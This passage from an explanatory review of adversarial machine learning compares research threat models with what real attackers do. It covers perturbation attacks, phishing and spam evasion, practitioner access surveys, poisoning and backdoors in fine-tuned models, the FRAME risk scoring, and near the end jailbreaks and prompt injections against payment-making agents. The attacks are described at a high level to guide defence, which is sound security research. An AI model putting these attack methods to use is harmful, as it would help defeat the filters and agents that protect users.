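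They also went through the examples that other researchers had used to justify the rules.

| Target | Attack in the research | What an attacker would probably do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Alter the sign slightly | Knock it over or put a bag over it |
| Malware detector | Change a few features of a given malicious program | Rewrite or encrypt any program that does the damage |
| Face recognition at a guarded entrance | Wear glasses that fool only the software | Wear a disguise that also fools the guard |
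| Traffic camera | Make the software misread a licence plate | Hide the plate from human reviewers too |
| Cheque reader | Make the software read a larger amount | Forge a cheque that a bank clerk would also accept |

In the last three cases, a person may check the result, so fooling only the software achieves little. In the first case, designers of self-driving cars must handle missing stop signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

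Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, accepted much of this criticism in 2019. They called norm limits "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defended research that uses them for two reasons. First, a precise limit gives researchers a well-defined measure of whether defences are improving. Second, a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

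An attack that works in a test by making small changes to the input is also realistic if the real attacker can make all the same changes. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a social network can set every pixel, and can also crop the picture or add a border. This person can fool the filter if small changes are enough to do so and they know as much about the filter as the attacker in the test.

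The argument for testing with small perturbations is much weaker for stop signs. A passer-by can't set the pixels in a car's camera image, and the published sticker attacks rarely worked on commercial cars. These tests don't show whether a car would miss a stop sign that somebody has knocked over. The argument is also weak for malware, because many of the feature lists within distance ε of the original don't belong to any working program.

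Passing the test is even weaker evidence of security, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with Madry and colleagues' defence for MNIST's handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken the defence within its budget, which let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and altered only the background, which left the digit easy to read but reduced the model's accuracy to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to cause a mistake.

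Raising ε wouldn't solve this problem, because a budget large enough to include the background changes would also let an attacker turn one digit into another.

Measurable progress has been less useful than researchers hoped. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the norm-limited problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions train directly against the measured attack and don't seem to carry over. The measurements were also unreliable, since later attacks showed that 18 defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. The rise in robust accuracy on RobustBench is real progress on a hard problem, but it is weak evidence that a filter for banned pictures will stop people who try to get around it.

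Some defences may help an attacker who uses what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, which is to submit unaltered inputs and hope the model makes a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. An attacker who can submit any unaltered picture would therefore succeed more than 12 times as often against the defended model.

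Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this, and the paper includes his view in a separate section. He argues that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. On most undefended models, an attacker can find a mistake with very high probability by taking one step along the gradient. This is a good reply if the attacker has gradients or a good substitute model, or needs one particular picture to get through. It doesn't apply to an attacker who has thousands of pictures and doesn't care which one the model gets wrong.

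### Reasons that have nothing to do with security

Researchers may want to study small perturbations even if no attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests would find a failure with a probability of only

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.001$$

A deliberate search is more likely than an accident to produce the worst case, so if a strong attacker can't make a system fail within certain limits, accidents within those limits probably won't either.

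A model may label ordinary photographs as well as a person does, yet do no better than guessing after small perturbations that a person would hardly notice. This suggests that the model recognises objects very differently from people.

Tiny changes are also practical to study because nobody has to label the altered images by hand. A photo of a cat still shows a cat after such a change. Gilmer and colleagues consider these good reasons for the research and suggest presenting more of it as work on machine learning, not security.

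A study's design should depend on its purpose. A test of a spam filter has to reflect what spammers can do, but a test of a car's vision in the worst possible conditions doesn't need a plausible attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, so the altered stop sign makes more sense as a worst-case test.

### What real attackers do

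In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence of how people attack machine learning systems outside the laboratory. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to phishing, in which a criminal imitates a well-known website to steal passwords. A security company gave them data from a deep-learning detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that criminals had used for decades.

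This sample could easily have missed the most skilful attackers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. It compares a page with the websites of known brands and treats a close imitation as phishing. It lets through pages with low similarity scores and sends those with middling scores to human analysts. An attacker with good gradients would aim for a low score, so no analyst would see the page. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

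A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages that had evaded the detector's stricter threshold and judged most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as suspicious, but the best pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. A company with limited staff should therefore fix the detector's mistakes on convincing pages first. The attack success rate against the detector alone wouldn't show which pages those are.

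People use simple tactics elsewhere too. The examples below all come from real use, though the last is harmless and involves people trying to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs.

| Attack | Where the attacker acts | Access needed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Text or pictures in an email | The ability to send mail | Misspell telltale words or put the advertisement in a picture |
| Pirated broadcasts | The video stream | The ability to post a stream | Crop the picture or film a screen |
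| Phishing | The attacker's own web page | A website | Use old tricks to make the page look different to software |
| "Not Hotdog" app | The object in front of the camera | The app and its answers | Photograph a granola bar or a dachshund in a hot dog costume |

None of these requires the model's weights, and an attacker may not even know that a model is involved. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The early layers often work without machine learning and block attacks that involve many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The response may also be delayed and can depend on several layers, so a spammer who gets blocked can't easily tell which change would have helped. A search that needs thousands of clear outputs from one model would be very hard to run here. Industry practitioners claim that only a small share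 of malicious activity gets through, but this is harder to assess because outsiders can't inspect the system. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

Even when attackers do search, the number of queries may not reflect how much work they did. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

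Researchers disagree about how well tests that use gradients represent real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't inspect or query the model and the features depend on one another. It considers simple changes made without feedback a more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) had earlier addressed the broader objection that real attackers don't use gradients, arguing that attackers could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

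The reply is reasonable if the attacker can see results and make enough attempts. Testing with gradients then makes sense, because they quickly find weaknesses that an attacker might find slowly. But the reply assumes that attackers would search this way and offers no evidence that they do. Commercial services can also be harder to attack than research models. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that the attacks do less well against real cloud services. It attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

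### What companies let outsiders reach

A lack of recorded attacks might mean that attackers have no access, or only that nobody has caught them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) studied access directly by asking people who build AI systems what outsiders can reach. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in at least part of an anonymous questionnaire about one of their projects.

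In the most common arrangement, found in 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not access the weights or training data. In another 25.1%, they had access to none of these. Only 4.1% of cases met the basic conditions for a white-box evasion attack, which are access to both the model and its inputs. Access to the inputs, with or without access to the model, existed in 34.6% of cases.

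The survey also asked how many queries outsiders can make. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks need, according to two earlier literature reviews.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this number | Evasion papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
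| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – | – |

The other 19.1% of practitioners didn't answer. Access tends to be all or nothing, while most attacks need a number of queries in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The row-by-row comparison overstates the gap, though, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more, and about 24% of the practitioners allow at least that many. An attacker with several accounts might also get around a low limit if it applies per account.

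The gap between research and practice at first looks wider for poisoning. In an earlier survey of 16 poisoning papers, 13 let the attacker tamper with 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said outsiders could reach their training data. The figure fell to 4.7% when Grosse and colleagues also required access to the model's inputs, which an attacker needs to trigger a backdoor.

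Attackers can reach training data indirectly. Among practitioners whose final training data was closed to outsiders, about one in six took more than half of it from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, so whoever published those models could have planted a backdoor. Controlling 10% of the public data in a training set would still be very hard. Attacks that need only a few hundred documents are much closer to what an outsider could do.

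The survey's figures are best read as rough estimates. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media, personal contacts and professional groups, and more than three quarters of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about language-model agents. The answers also describe permitted access, so they don't account for attackers who gain white-box access by stealing the weights.

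### Rating how feasible an attack is

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to turn this kind of information into a ranking of attacks for a particular system. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about what that person can do. Each answer becomes a score between 0 and 1. The feasibility of an attack $a$ is the product of the scores for everything it requires:

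$$F(a)=\prod_{f\in M_F(a)}\text{Score}(f)$$

Here $M_F(a)$ is the set of requirements. If an attack needs three things that score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, its feasibility is 0.2. If any of them is impossible, the feasibility is zero. FRAME puts these products on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies them by success rates from published studies and a score for the possible damage to give each attack a risk score of up to 10.

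One of the six systems in the trial ranks customer reviews on a shopping site. The attacker poses as a buyer and can post reviews. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.98, was to keep submitting different reviews and watch which ones rose to the top. Designing reviews against a substitute model scored 5.59, and copying the ranking model scored 2.68. This order seems sensible, since the attacker presumably wants to promote or harm a product and has little use for a copy of the model.

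Three experts gave FRAME's attack rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. These scores are weaker evidence because the experts discussed the systems as a group after seeing FRAME's results. Asking them to rank the attacks first would have been a better test. They suggested adding a question about query volume, since monitoring may expose an attacker who makes many attempts. Its omission is serious because the top-ranked attack consists of submitting reviews repeatedly.

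Shapira and colleagues' calculation also has problems. They say the damage score increases with the severity of the harm, but their printed formula multiplies terms of the form $1-\text{severity}$, so the score falls as severity rises. They probably meant one minus that product. In one example, they assume that adversarial training reduces an attack's success rate to 30% and multiply the old risk score by 0.3, which lowers it from 5.98 to 1.80. But the old score already included a success rate. If the attack had also succeeded 30% of the time before the training, the score would still fall by 70%, even though the training had changed nothing.

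The success rates come from academic papers, and a language model extracted most of the details. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. About 52% of the records describe white-box attacks, which few of the practitioners' systems would allow. FRAME looks for the studies that best match the system and rules out some attacks that need more feedback than the attacker gets. But it can't correct a success rate that nobody has tested outside a laboratory, and the tests of traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars showed that the error could be large.

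### Designing for the worst attacker or the likely one

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that operators should spend their money on defending against likely attacks, because real attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, say that testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it is of very little use.

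An operator may sensibly buy a filter that stops most of today's spam even though an expert could evade it. But the operator shouldn't describe the filter as secure against experts, and a researcher who makes that claim has to test the filter against them.

A threat model can also be too pessimistic if it assumes the attacker knows everything, as Huang and colleagues warn in a passage quoted by Gilmer and colleagues. The defender may then give up accuracy to stop attacks that never happen. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers in which one defended model is worth using only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs, and another is never the best choice. The 7.1% threshold is close to the figure for the RobustBench leader.

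That kind of calculation treats the share of skilled attackers as fixed, but the share may rise once a defence blocks the easy methods. Spammers, for example, misspelled words because filters had learned the usual spellings. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter that coped with the misspellings. It was useful because many spammers relied on them, though a determined spammer could still get through.

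How much a mismatch between assumed and real attackers matters depends on how quickly the operator can respond and how much damage a single successful attack does. The operator of a spam filter can collect new examples and retrain it, and a few unwanted advertisements do little harm in the meantime, so it is reasonable to design the filter against the likely attacker. Someone who releases a model's weights can't recall them, and an agent that sends money to a criminal may not get it back. Those cases call for a much stronger assumed attacker, even if nobody has seen one yet.

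Operators often don't need to choose which type of attacker to defend against if they can change something other than the model. For example, requiring approval for an agent's payments protects against both clumsy and carefully optimised prompt injections.

The worst-case attacker is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An image test has an original picture, a correct label and a limit on how much the picture can change. A person writing a jailbreak can start from any text, and somebody has to decide whether the reply is harmful. The two judges in the repeated-sampling experiments didn't always agree. A threat model for jailbreaks therefore has to define harm as well as the attacker's powers, and people may reasonably disagree about both.

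The likely human attacker may also be more dangerous than an automated one, as people were in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. Real attackers seldom compute gradients, but this offers a chatbot's operator little reassurance, because a person who is good with words may not need them.
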